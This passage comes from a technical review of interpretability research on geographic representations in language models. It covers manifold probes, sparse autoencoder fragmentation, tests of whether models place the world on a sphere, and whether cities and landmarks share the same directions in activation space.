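with the smallest values of ν. A small ν means that the activations predict the function with little error and that the function bends little.

The last stage recovers the surface by running a regression in the opposite direction, from the functions to the activations. For each function $f_k$, it finds the vector $u_k$ that best describes how the activations change when $f_k$ increases. Since each function has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, $u_k$ is just the average of the activations weighted by the function's values. The estimated surface is

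$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z) .$$

This works because, under the assumptions above, the average of $w^\top x$ at location $z$ equals $w^\top \phi(z)$ plus a constant. So every function a linear formula can predict is the height of the surface along some direction. Enough of these heights together give the shape of the surface, and the vectors $u_k$ show how it sits in activation space.

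### The map of the United States in Llama-2-7B

Modell fitted the probe to half of the 17,381 US places and tested it on the rest. He did this for every layer of Llama-2-7B and showed the surface for layer 16, halfway through the network. As with latitude and longitude, the functions became more predictable through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

Throughout the network, three functions of location had a considerably higher R² on the test places than all the others. The best of them is the function mentioned earlier that beat both latitude and longitude. This result is more convincing because of the bending penalty. Latitude and longitude rise at a constant rate, so they have no penalty, while a curved function must be easier to predict by enough to outweigh its penalty. The activations therefore seem to contain a map that doesn't follow the compass directions exactly.

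Modell then looked at the 32 most predictable functions. Any rotation of them describes the same surface equally well, just as one can draw the axes of a map at any angle. He used a *Varimax* rotation, which favours functions that are close to 0 for most places and large for a few. After this rotation, many of the functions each picked out a single state.

Modell says that the states are approximately separated, but the separation may be far from sharp. He applied the same method to the release dates of songs, films and books, and the rotated functions mostly corresponded to decades. The activations for a single title predicted these functions only moderately well, with test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44.

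The number of training places also limits what the probe can show. Modell notes that the method assumes many more examples than the representation has dimensions, but here there were only about 8,700 training places for 4,096 dimensions. The separate test set reveals overfitting, but the less predictable functions could still be inaccurate. For larger models, he suggests collecting tens of thousands of examples or first reducing the activations to their principal components.

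### Smooth sheet or patchwork of states?

A smooth sheet could also produce rotated functions that look like a patchwork, because varimax favours functions that are large in only a few places and so tends to divide any surface into compact patches. With 32 functions, each patch would cover about 1/32 of the places. The average state has 1/48 of them, so the patches would be roughly the size of states even if the model did not represent states. Patch edges that follow state borders would be stronger evidence for a patchwork. Modell's maps suggest that many do, but he does not measure how closely they match or compare them with the edges of patches from a surface that ignores borders.

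The estimated surface's continuity isn't evidence that the representations form a smooth sheet either. The probe fits every function as a sum of smooth bumps and penalizes bending, so the estimated surface can't break at a border. If the activations jumped between Kansas and Nebraska, the surface would have a steep slope there.

The three highly predictable functions are more informative. A model with a separate, unrelated feature for each of 48 states would have 47 independent functions of location (one fewer than the number of states because each function averages 0), and there would be no obvious reason for predictability to drop sharply after the third. A broad map with finer detail added on top would explain the drop well, and so would a hierarchy. A model that also sorted states into four large regions, such as the Northeast, South, Midwest and West, would need exactly three functions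 to separate them. The result therefore counts against unrelated state features but not against a hierarchy. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for missing countries similarly counted against unrelated country features.

Leaving out a whole state would be a better and much harder test than Modell's random split. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activations, proposes that the geometry such a method recovers should also contain examples missing from its training data. If Modell fitted the surface without Kansas, the smoothness penalty would make it fill the gap from Nebraska, Oklahoma, Colorado and Missouri. Places in Kansas should then lie near the filled-in part if the model's surface is smooth, and away from it if Kansas has a feature of its own. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes lost fairly little accuracy on states left out of their training data, which is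 encouraging for a smooth surface, but a linear probe can locate Kansas from only part of the activations and ignore a separate Kansas feature.

One could also check whether the smooth surface predicts the activations of test places better than the average activations of their state do. If it did, the model would have to encode something about location within states.

### What supplying the coordinates rules out

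The Manifold Probe is a supervised method, because the researcher gives it the location of each place. This supervision lets it find a surface that accounts for only a small part of the variance. It is also more flexible than an ordinary probe because the researcher doesn't have to assume that latitude and longitude are the right functions to look for.

But the probe can only find functions of location, and many things are functions of location, including rainfall, altitude and each party's vote share. If Llama-2-7B had a feature for humid places, the probe would find a spatial feature that is high along the Gulf Coast, and the method couldn't distinguish it from a feature for the Gulf Coast itself. Like an ordinary probe's R², the list of functions doesn't show how much of the variance in the activations is associated with location. The vectors $u_k$ would help, since their squared lengths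 give the variance associated with each function.

A surface that the probe finds does not necessarily affect the model's answers. Modell tested for this effect by changing activations along the surface for release dates, but did not run the test for places.

### Shapes found without coordinates

Principal components can be computed without the places' coordinates, and in Gurnee and Tegmark's data about a dozen of them were enough to put places in roughly the right order. Bhalla and colleagues also used principal components, on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. They found smooth curves for concepts such as age, temperature and the days of the week, and a curved surface for colours. But they wrote prompts that differed in little except the concept of interest, so the concept was likely to dominate the components.

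For geography, they describe the shape as a "hierarchical tree", a label that appears in a table of their datasets without supporting analysis. The roughly 4,000 prompts gave coordinates rather than names, followed by "are in the country of". Since the prompts call for a country, the model is likely to group locations by country. The tree is consistent with a hierarchy of regions, but it may reflect the prompts more than how the model represents places.

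Sparse autoencoders also need no coordinates, and their features often look like regions. De Sabbata and colleagues, for example, found features for Wales and southern Italy. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) studied Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet and found one feature for San Francisco in an autoencoder with about a million features. That feature split into two in an autoencoder with 4 million features, and into eleven more specific ones in an autoencoder with 34 million.

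These features do not show that the model itself divides the world into regions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that an autoencoder has to break up a continuous surface if it can use only a few directions at a time. Suppose that a concept fills part of a $d$-dimensional subspace, that its vectors have length $t$, and that the autoencoder may use $k$ directions for each input, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To keep the error below ε, it needs at least

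$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions in total, where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on ε. A map-like sheet on a sphere in three dimensions has $d = 3$. If the autoencoder can use only one direction for each place, the exponent is 2, so halving the error makes this minimum four times as large. The number of patches then depends on the accuracy the researcher asks for. The eleven San Francisco features could likewise reflect the size of the autoencoder rather than eleven divisions in the model.

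Bhalla and colleagues observed this fragmentation when they trained five types of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and checked how many features it took to rebuild each concept's shape. They found many overlapping, partly redundant features, a pattern they call *dilution*. It is a messy mixture of two ideal cases, one where a small fixed group of features spans the whole shape and one where each feature covers a separate region. For calendar years, some features marked the decade while others responded to the last digit.

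Researchers can try to reassemble a surface from the features that each cover part of it, but similar directions are a poor guide to which features belong together. *Scaling Monosemanticity* did find features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both also in San Francisco, near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. But Bhalla and colleagues point out that features covering neighbouring parts of a surface need not point in similar directions, and in their tests, looking at which features are active together worked better. This approach recovered the shapes for temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed an unexpected one for scientific uncertainty. They do not report a surface for places. Dalili and Mahdavi instead give each feature a whole subspace, and in Mistral-7B one feature's subspace contained all the months, arranged in a ring in calendar order. If places lie on a sheet, the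 same method should be able to capture the whole sheet in one feature.

### Cases between a sheet and a patchwork

Smooth shapes can also consist of separate features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to record which of 10,000 words occur in passages from Wikipedia. Each word was either present or absent, so the input contained no continuous quantity such as the time of year. When the autoencoder had to compress the words into 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months still formed a circle, because months that are close in the year tend to occur in the same passages.

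A language model could arrange places in the same way, with one feature per state and overlapping directions for neighbouring states. The centres of the states would then lie on a smooth sheet, even if all the places within a state shared one point. The model would pass the test with Kansas left out, at least roughly, and would fail only a test of order within states, so smoothness between regions needs to be tested separately from detail within them.

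A model can also hold an accurate map without any sheet, so failing to find a sheet would not prove that a model has no map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines a version of GPT2-XL trained on random walks through Manhattan. The model has a feature direction for each of 4,516 intersections, and 90% of the variance among these directions lies in 244 dimensions. Intersections with the same legal next moves cluster together, wherever they are in the city. The researchers could still recover the street map from how the activations changed. They added the feature for one intersection, gave the model a legal move, and checked which intersection's feature grew most. This model learned from routes rather than ordinary text, so the result is not direct evidence about place names.

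Estimates of intrinsic dimension could in principle detect a sheet without using any coordinates. The common methods measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) applied several estimators to location encoders, whose only input is a pair of coordinates. For SINR, an encoder with 256 dimensions, four estimators gave values from 2.19 to 3.36. For SatCLIP-L40, another encoder, three estimators based on distances gave values between 2 and 2.4, but one based on angles gave 8.08.

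The dimension should be close to 2 for these networks, so the disagreement is a reason to doubt the estimators. Language models would be harder still, because an estimate from the full activations would also include every other way in which place names differ. No published study appears to report an estimate for place names. To describe the map, an estimate would have to use only the subspace that holds location, and researchers currently use coordinates to find that subspace.

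## Do models represent positions on a sphere?

A map of the United States has an edge on every side, so a flat sheet is the natural shape for it. On a world map, the left and right edges are the same line, the 180° meridian (or antimeridian), which runs through the Pacific. If a model stored longitude as a single number, nearby places on opposite sides of this line would have very different values. Storing positions on a sphere would avoid this problem because a sphere has no edge.

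### Longitude as a number or as a direction

Take two points on the equator, at 179° E and 179° W. As numbers, their longitudes are 179 and −179, which differ by 358. On the ground the points are only 2° apart, or about 222 km. The break disappears if three coordinates describe each place instead of two:

$$u = (\cos\varphi \cos\lambda,\; \cos\varphi \sin\lambda,\; \sin\varphi) .$$

This is the place's position on a globe of radius 1, measured from the centre. The two points become (−0.9998, 0.0175, 0) and (−0.9998, −0.0175, 0). The straight line between them is 0.035 long, which is again about 222 km on a globe the size of the Earth.

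Engineers who build location encoders have to choose between these formats. *CartoVec* (2026) uses the three coordinates above to avoid the break at the antimeridian and the problem at the poles, where every longitude refers to the same place. *A Review of Location Encoding for GeoAI* (2021) describes an older solution, which takes the sine and cosine of the longitude and of twice the latitude. This removes the break at 180° but gives the North and South Poles the same latitude values. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* includes encoders with and without this break in their inputs. SINR takes the sine and cosine of longitude, so its output can't jump at the antimeridian, while Climplicit takes longitude divided by 180°, which jumps from 1 to −1 there.

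Language models are trained on place names rather than coordinates, so training determines whether their representation of longitude breaks at the 180° meridian. Distances between large cities are enough to test for this. Los Angeles is about 8,800 km from both London and Tokyo, but on a flat map split at that meridian, it is 118° of longitude from London and 258° from Tokyo. A model that represents positions on a flat map would therefore place Tokyo about twice as far from Los Angeles as London is, while one that represents them on a globe would place the two equally far away. A real test would need many such comparisons, because Los Angeles and London also share a language, which could bring their representations closer together.

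The score of an ordinary linear probe can't show whether a model represents positions on a sphere. If a model placed its representations on a perfect sphere, with places spread evenly over it, the best linear formula would reach an R² of 0.99 for latitude but only 9/16, or 0.56, for longitude, because no linear formula can keep rising all the way around a circle. Few real places lie near the antimeridian, so with a realistic spread over the continents the figure for longitude rises to nearly 0.9, by a rough estimate. The 0.90 that Barenholtz measured for Llama-2-7B is therefore compatible with both a globe and a flat map.

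### A loss that follows the globe

The squared error of an ordinary probe also treats the antimeridian as an edge. For a place at 179° E on the equator, a prediction of 179° W has a squared error of 358², or 128,164. A prediction of 0°, almost on the opposite side of the Earth, has one of only 179², or 32,041.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues replaced this error with the great-circle distance between the predicted and true positions, summed over all places. In the formula for this distance, given earlier, longitude enters only through the sine of half the difference. Since sin 179° equals sin 1°, a difference of 358° has the same effect as one of 2°. The cosines also correct for a degree of longitude covering less ground near the poles. Minimising this loss has no closed-form solution, so they fitted the probe by gradient descent.

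For GPT-Neo, the great-circle loss gave a better map than squared error. Squared error turned each country into a shapeless blob and mixed Chinese and Japanese cities together, whereas the great-circle loss grouped each country's cities on its own territory. But the improvement may have little to do with spherical geometry. The great-circle loss adds up distances rather than their squares, so a few badly misplaced cities have less influence on the fit.

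The probe still predicted longitude as a single number. If the activations for places along the equator formed a closed ring, a linear probe's output would change gradually around the ring and return to its starting value. It could not rise by 360° over the full circuit, so it would have to fall back through the same longitudes. A probe that predicts the three coordinates of $u$ avoids this problem.

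### Looking for holes

*Persistent homology* identifies a shape by its holes. It links all points within a distance ε of each other, fills in every triangle and tetrahedron whose edges are all present, and repeats this with larger values of ε. It records the ε at which each separate piece, loop and enclosed void appears and the ε at which it disappears. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that features lasting over a wide range of ε are real structure and short-lived ones are noise.

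| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet, flat or curved | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring, or a world map rolled into an open cylinder | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 48 unrelated states | 48 | 0 | 0 |

Any loop drawn on a sphere can shrink to a point, so a sphere has no loops in the topological sense. Its only topological difference from a sheet is the void it encloses.

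Empty oceans make this void hard to detect. On a perfect globe with only large mainland cities, and with distances measured along the surface, the method can't close the gap over the Pacific until it links cities about 10,500 km apart, such as Auckland and Los Angeles. At about 12,200 km, it begins to link points spaced evenly around the whole globe, and their tetrahedra fill the interior. The void exists only between these two distances, so even a perfect globe would produce a short-lived feature that looks like noise.

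An uneven scale also makes the void harder to detect. In simulations with a torus, *Graphical Model-based Inference on Persistent Homology* (2025) found that the void lasted three times as long in a fat torus as in a thin one. A model that stored latitude more weakly than longitude would have a flattened globe, so its void would probably also be short-lived.

Random noise can also hide a shape. *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow* (2026) studies small patches of motion in video. Other evidence suggests that these patches lie on a torus, but persistent homology applied directly to samples of 500 patches gave no strong evidence of one.

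Researchers have used persistent homology on language models, but apparently not yet on place representations. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B made-up rules about the days of the week. The activations formed one dominant loop when the rule put the days in a cycle, and none when it put them in a family tree. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) analyses token activations, but computes only pieces and loops. This would not be enough to tell whether a world map is a sphere or a flat sheet, since both have one piece and no loops.

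### Fitting rival shapes to cities

A different approach is to propose several shapes and check which fits best. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, by Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, does this for several concepts, including the locations of cities.

The researcher expresses each candidate shape as a distance function $d_{ij}$, which states how far apart items $i$ and $j$ would be if the shape were right. The method then looks for a linear projection $W$, here to three dimensions, that gives the activations $x$ those distances:

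$$\min_W \sum_{i<j} \bigl( \|W(x_i - x_j)\|^2 - d_{ij}^2 \bigr)^2 .$$

The score is the *stress* on items that played no part in the fitting:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \bigl( \|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d_{ij} \bigr)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2} .$$

A stress of 0 means that all the distances match. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so a higher number means a better fit.

In the city experiment, each prompt listed where three people live, in sentences of the form "<name> lives in <city>", and ended with "The person who lives closest to <name> is". The team sampled the cities evenly by location, and most were prominent. The reported scores come from activations at the last token of the city where the person in the question lives. The three models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, all from 2024.

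| Shape | Distance between two cities | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat map | straight line between (latitude, longitude) pairs | 1.931 | 1.768 | 1.947 |
| Cylinder | straight line after wrapping longitude around a tube | 2.071 | 1.906 | 2.070 |
| Geodesic | great-circle distance | 2.118 | 1.975 | 2.073 |
| Sphere | straight line through the globe | 2.285 | 2.135 | 2.248 |

The sphere fits best in all three models, and the flat map fits worst. If the logarithms are natural, the typical error in a distance is 32% to 34% of the typical distance for the sphere and 38% to 41% for the flat map. The sphere's lead over the geodesic shape is unsurprising, because no arrangement of points in three dimensions has straight-line distances equal to all the great-circle distances on a globe. If the activations lie on a sphere, a linear projection recovers the straight-line distances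 through it.

The sphere's lead over the flat map is harder to interpret, because part of it may be an artifact of the score. Straight-line distances through a globe vary less around their average than distances on a flat map, so they are easier to match by chance. Suppose cities are spread evenly over the globe and a projection puts them at random positions in three dimensions, at the best possible scale. By a rough calculation, −log S would be about 1.4 for the sphere and 1.0 for the flat map. This gap of 0.4 is at least as large as the gaps of 0.30 to 0.37 in the table.

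Tiblias and colleagues ran controls with shuffled labels, and for calendar dates the scores fell to between 0.8 and 1.0, not to 0. But they ran them only for the best shape on each task. A shuffled score for each of the four shapes would show how much of the sphere's lead is real. They also warn that stress scores for different shapes are often close, and the city scores have no error bars.

The fit could also come from features that identify countries rather than positions on a sphere. A projection can place unrelated country features on a globe as easily as on a flat map, and a random split leaves most countries in both halves of the data. Gemma's fitted projection shows clear clusters at the positions of the continents, which would also be consistent with a hierarchy of regions. On the task itself, the models named the right person in 49% to 55% of cases, close to the 50% expected from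 guessing between the two remaining people.

### Ranking cities across the Pacific

Feuerstein and colleagues asked more directly whether embeddings treat longitude as circular. They took the populated places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world set that had more than 2.5 million page views, added the country to each name, as in "Manhattan, United States", and embedded the results with Google's text-embedding-004.

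They ranked the places by cosine similarity to an axis between example places, as described earlier. One straight axis can't follow a circle, so they divided the globe into three arcs and used a separate axis for each.

| Arc | Kendall's τ | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.788 | 0.79 |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.451 | 0.70 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan, across the Pacific | 0.848 | 0.931 |

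The arc that crosses the antimeridian scores best, and Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the model "may be capturing a circular representation of longitude".

The result is evidence against a representation of longitude as a single straight line. On such a line, longitude would fall from 140° to −74° along an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan. The axis would separate the two sides of the Pacific correctly but reverse the order of places on each side, putting Auckland before Tokyo and Los Angeles after Manhattan. With equally many places on each side, the correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs would nearly cancel, and τ would be close to 0.

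However, few large cities lie between Japan and California, so most of the places on this arc fall into two groups. If the groups were equally large, an axis that only separated them, with a random order inside each, would reach a τ of about 0.5. The measured 0.848 requires some order within the groups, but that order could arise without a circular representation. For example, the western United States could score closer to Tokyo because texts link it more often with Asia.

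Each arc has its own axis, fitted to its own ends, so the three results don't show that the arcs join into a ring. Every input includes the country, and the scores come from a single embedding model. The middle arc's weak result is also a problem, because that arc crosses the most land. Feuerstein and colleagues think the cities on that arc may be too close together to rank well. They describe a projection onto a circle as work in progress.

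### The night sky

The best evidence that language models represent positions on a sphere concerns stars rather than cities. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) tested whether models arrange objects in the night sky by their positions as seen from Earth. Astronomers give these positions as declination, which corresponds to latitude, and right ascension, which corresponds to longitude and jumps from 360° to 0°.

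They used 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 official constellations and 15 others, such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about nearness, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", and saved the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. The seven open models were Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral Large 2 and GLM-4.5-Air.

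The probe was much more restricted than those used for places. It received only the eight largest principal components, rather than thousands of activations, and predicted an object's three coordinates on a sphere of radius 1. Berdnikov and Liokumovich left out one object at a time, fitted the probe to the others and predicted the missing one. At their best layers, all the models except gpt-oss-120b had an R² between 0.65 and 0.85 and a median error between 12° and 21°. A probe with no information would have a median error of about 90°. Constellations typically have a radius of 10° to 15°, so the better predictions are off by roughly one constellation.

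A flat chart of the sky could produce part of this result, because declination is almost the same as one of the three coordinates on the sphere and right ascension is correlated with another. To separate the two shapes, Berdnikov and Liokumovich used squared distances between objects. As shown earlier for places, squared distances add up when a representation consists of independent parts at right angles to each other. They therefore fitted the squared distance between every two objects in the top eight components as a weighted sum of squared differences in five coordinates:

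$$\|v_i - v_j\|^2 \approx \sum_{k=1}^{5} \beta_k \,(c_{ik} - c_{jk})^2 .$$

Here $v_i$ is the representation of object $i$, averaged over the prompts, and $c_{ik}$ is its value on coordinate $k$. Three of the coordinates are the sphere's, and the other two are the chart's declination and right ascension. Two stars with right ascensions of 359° and 1° are far apart on the chart but close in all three sphere coordinates, so such pairs can show which shape the model uses. The weight on right ascension was zero or negative, while the weights on the coordinates unique to the sphere stayed clearly positive. This rules out a flat chart in the top eight components, though not in the smaller ones.

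They also checked whether the models hold a three-dimensional map of space, with distant stars farther from the centre. The distance from the centre had no consistent relation to a star's true distance. It depended mainly on the type of object, with constellations farther out than stars.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich call this the first curved representation of more than one dimension that can't be split into one-dimensional parts. Tiblias and colleagues had already reported a spherical representation of cities, but without a test that distinguishes a sphere from a flat map as directly.

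The probe results could still reflect an object's constellation rather than its position, just as results for places could reflect country. When Betelgeuse is held out, the probe still trains on Rigel, the Orion Nebula and Orion itself. Several prompts also ask for the nearest constellation, so the activation at the last token may mostly reflect the constellation name the model is about to produce. Eighty-eight unrelated constellation features would not fit into eight components, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but a few features for large regions of the sky would. Holding out a whole region would be a stricter test than holding out single objects.

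How clearly the sphere appeared also depended on the prompt. With general sentences such as "the age of X is estimated to be", R² was almost zero in the top eight components, and even 32 components gave only a weak signal.

When asked directly for coordinates, the models that reason before answering placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within 1° of their true positions. This includes gpt-oss-120b, where the probe found little. These answers are far more precise than the sphere, so the sphere does not fully account for them, and its role remains unclear.

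### From the sky back to the Earth

The sky result shows that a language model can arrange positions on a sphere without being shown one. This makes it more plausible that models represent places on a globe, but the two cases differ in ways that make a spherical representation more likely for the sky.

Constellations cover the whole sky, so every object has named neighbours on all sides. On Earth, the Pacific separates East Asia from the Americas, and few texts describe a city in one as close to a city in the other. If a model learns positions from which places texts mention together, the link across the Pacific is the weakest. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also raise the possibility that models learn the positions of stars from such co-mentions. Everyday writing also reflects a yearly cycle in the sky, because different constellations are visible in the evening as the seasons change. Time zones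 are perhaps the closest equivalent for longitude.

Models clearly contain precise enough location information to test the global shape. The probe on Llama-2-7B had a median error of 758 km for places, while median errors of 12° to 21° would be about 1,300 to 2,300 km on the Earth's surface. The comparison is loose because that probe used thousands of activations and thousands of training places.

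Theory does not settle the question either. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), which trains small models on the coordinates of real cities, argues that nothing pushes a nonlinear network towards a globe rather than a plane, whatever the world's actual shape. The project first tried spherical coordinates and then chose a flat map. Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, describe geographic maps in language models as "curved sheets". Any part of a globe is a curved sheet, so this description is compatible with a globe, but it isn't evidence for one. Across the 4,500 km of the mainland United States, the Earth's surface bulges by only about 400 km, so a much stronger bend in a model's map of the country must have some other cause.

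Only worldwide data can therefore show whether the edges join. The squared-distance test for the sky would need almost no changes to work for cities, with pairs such as Tokyo and Los Angeles replacing stars on either side of 0°. Models like those in the sky study would be the natural choice, since they are far larger than the three that Tiblias and colleagues used.

Predicting three coordinates would also make Barenholtz's test with missing continents fairer. To locate the Americas without any American training data, his probe had to predict longitudes far outside its training range. With three coordinates, a typical American city falls outside the range of the other continents only in $\cos\varphi \sin\lambda$. If a model represented positions on a sphere, a probe trained on the other four continents should at least predict the remaining two coordinates.

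## Do cities, landmarks and countries share one spatial representation?

Most of these results come from lists of places that mix towns with lakes, bridges and buildings. A single probe could place them all on one map even if the model stored the latitude of cities along one direction and the latitude of lakes along another. Such a map therefore doesn't show that the model uses one spatial representation for every kind of place.

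### Three possible arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, all kinds of place lie on *one surface*, so a landmark has nearly the same representation as the city around it. Each kind could also lie on a *shifted copy* of that surface. Every landmark would then differ from a city at the same location by the same vector, but moving north would change the activations of both kinds in the same way. Or each kind could use *separate directions*, so that moving north would change a city's activations along one direction and a landmark's along an unrelated one.

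A hypothetical model represents each place with three numbers that store only its latitude, rounded here to 30° or 60°. Akershus Fortress is in Oslo, and the Great Pyramid is just outside Cairo.

| | Cairo | Great Pyramid | Oslo | Akershus Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surface | (30, 0, 0) | (30, 0, 0) | (60, 0, 0) | (60, 0, 0) |
| Shifted copies | (30, 0, 0) | (40, 0, 1) | (60, 0, 0) | (70, 0, 1) |
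| Separate directions | (30, 0, 0) | (0, 30, 0) | (60, 0, 0) | (0, 60, 0) |

A probe trained on cities and landmarks together can predict every latitude correctly in all three cases. For one surface, its weights are (1, 0, 0). For shifted copies, they are (1, 0, −10), where the last entry identifies landmarks so the probe can subtract 10 for them. For separate directions, they are (1, 1, 0), which adds the two latitude entries.

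A probe trained only on cities has the weights (1, 0, 0) each time, because the other entries never vary among cities and the ridge penalty keeps their weights at zero. Its predictions for the two landmarks differ:

| | Great Pyramid | Akershus Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| One surface | 30° | 60° |
| Shifted copies | 40° | 70° |
| Separate directions | 0° | 0° |

With shifted copies, the city probe places both landmarks 10° too far north but in the right order, while with separate directions it gives both the same latitude. So testing a probe on a kind of place missing from its training data can reveal separate directions. It can't reliably distinguish one surface from shifted copies, because the error arises only if the offset lies partly along the latitude direction. For example, if the two landmarks were (30, 0, 1) and (60, 0, 1), the city probe would locate both correctly.

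Real models could also fall between these cases. If the latitude directions for cities and landmarks are at an angle θ, the city probe multiplies each landmark's distance from the average latitude by cos θ. Without noise or an offset, its R² on landmarks is 1 − (1 − cos θ)². This is 0.98 for an angle of 30° and 0.75 for 60°, so a high R² on a kind of place left out of the probe's training doesn't show that the directions coincide.

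*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* gives a controlled example of a joint probe hiding such a difference. A small transformer learned seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, each identified only by a code. Fine-tuning then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. When the fine-tuning included a task about distances, a probe trained on 4,000 real cities failed on Atlantis, with errors nearly ten times as large as after fine-tuning on other tasks. But when the probe's training data included some Atlantis cities, the results from both kinds of fine-tuning looked much alike on a flat map.

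A model that learned about Atlantis from the start represented it as well as any other city, so Atlantis's location was not the problem. Where a network stores a set of places can therefore depend on how it learned them. Language models learn about lakes, railway stations and countries from different kinds of text, so they could plausibly represent them along separate directions.

### Leaving out a kind of place

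Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it on Llama-2. They left all places of one kind out of the probe's training data, then tested the probe on that kind. The table shows the average proximity error for these places, first with an ordinary train-test split and then with the whole kind left out.

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.120 → 0.151 | 0.206 → 0.262 | 0.313 → 0.367 |
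| Llama-2-13B | 0.117 → 0.147 | 0.197 → 0.259 | 0.310 → 0.377 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.113 → 0.147 | 0.173 → 0.203 | 0.266 → 0.322 |

The errors rise by 17% to 31%, whereas leaving out a country more than doubled them. As before, 0.5 is too easy a baseline. If places filled a disc evenly, a probe that put them all at the centre would have a proximity error of only about 0.3, assuming the predictions it is compared with are accurate. The earlier estimate for a similar constant prediction on the world map was about 0.35.

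The errors for the world and the United States are clearly lower, which is hard to explain if each kind of place has its own unrelated directions. The errors for New York are not clearly lower, so they provide little evidence either way.

Gurnee and Tegmark never held out the type of place that made up most of a dataset, so populated places were always in the training data for the world map. Their test therefore shows that a probe trained mostly on towns also works for natural features and structures, but it doesn't show the reverse. For example, the representation of the Eiffel Tower might contain a faint copy of the one for Paris as well as location information of its own. A probe trained on towns could use the copy, but a probe trained on landmarks might rely on the other information and fail on towns.

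The test also leaves every country in the training data. If the Great Pyramid and Cairo share a feature for Egypt, a probe that has learned where Egyptian towns are will put the pyramid in roughly the right place. The different kinds of place could then share a set of country labels rather than a surface. Leaving out a country and a kind of place together, for example by training on towns outside Egypt and testing on Egyptian landmarks, would distinguish between the two explanations.

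Shared names could also explain some of the transfer between kinds of place. A college is often named after its town, and a New York school and station may both carry the name of their street. Static word vectors would benefit from such shared words too, but Barenholtz critiques only the ordinary probe results, not the test with missing kinds. It is therefore unclear how much of the transfer simple word associations could explain.

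### Common directions with offsets

The largest principal components in Gurnee and Tegmark's data separate the places by kind. This counts against a single surface in the full activation space, where landmarks and towns would be mixed together. Probes also do modestly worse on kinds of place missing from their training data. Together, these results favour shifted copies, in which the kinds are far apart but location changes their activations in similar directions.

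In the additive model described earlier, properties other than location, including the kind of place, shift a representation. If the shift for kind of place is at right angles to the location directions, projecting onto those directions merges the separate surfaces for cities, landmarks and countries into one. Whether the model has one surface then depends on whether we consider the whole vector or only its location part.

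An offset that lies partly along the probe's direction is more harmful. Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of songs, films and books may contain an example. When they left out one of these kinds, the proximity error for release dates in Llama-2-70B rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the rank correlation stayed high, so the probe still put the titles in roughly the right order. They attribute the error to a constant that does not carry over between kinds, which are unevenly distributed over time. The proximity errors for places could also include a constant shift, a difference in direction or both.

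Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights resemble the probe's direction, and found some that follow location for every kind of place in their data. They consider this stronger evidence for a unified representation. But they compared the neurons with a probe trained on all kinds of place together. In the example with separate directions, that probe's weights are (1, 1, 0), and a neuron with the same weights would follow the latitude of both cities and landmarks. Such a neuron would show that the model combines the two representations somewhere, but it wouldn't show that they share a direction.

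Feuerstein and colleagues used Google's text-embedding-004 to embed the bare names of a varied set of well-known places, including Stonehenge, Machu Picchu and many World Heritage sites. They built the latitude and longitude axes from just two pairs of example places each, which leaves less room for combining separate directions. Projections onto these axes had Pearson correlations of 0.80 with true latitude and 0.94 with true longitude.

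An axis built from so few examples is very unlikely to be a sum of unrelated directions for many kinds of place. Subtracting one example from another of the same kind also cancels any constant offset they share. But the test held out no kind of place, and embeddings can score well on places spread across the world by capturing only the continent or country.

The Statue of Liberty landed far from New York, which Feuerstein and colleagues attribute to its many replicas or to the ordinary words in its name. Cities have this problem less often. Landmarks could therefore score worse than cities even if both lie on the same surface, because a model identifies landmarks less reliably.

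### Measuring the overlap directly

*Principal angles* measure how far two subspaces overlap. A researcher estimates the location directions separately for cities and landmarks and puts them into matrices $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. The singular values of $Q_1^\top Q_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles:

$$\cos\theta_k = \sigma_k\!\left(Q_1^\top Q_2\right) .$$

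If both angles between two planes are 0°, the planes span the same directions, and if both are 90°, they share no direction. The angles don't depend on the planes' offsets, so they would show whether cities, landmarks and countries use separate directions, but not whether they lie on one surface or on shifted copies of it.

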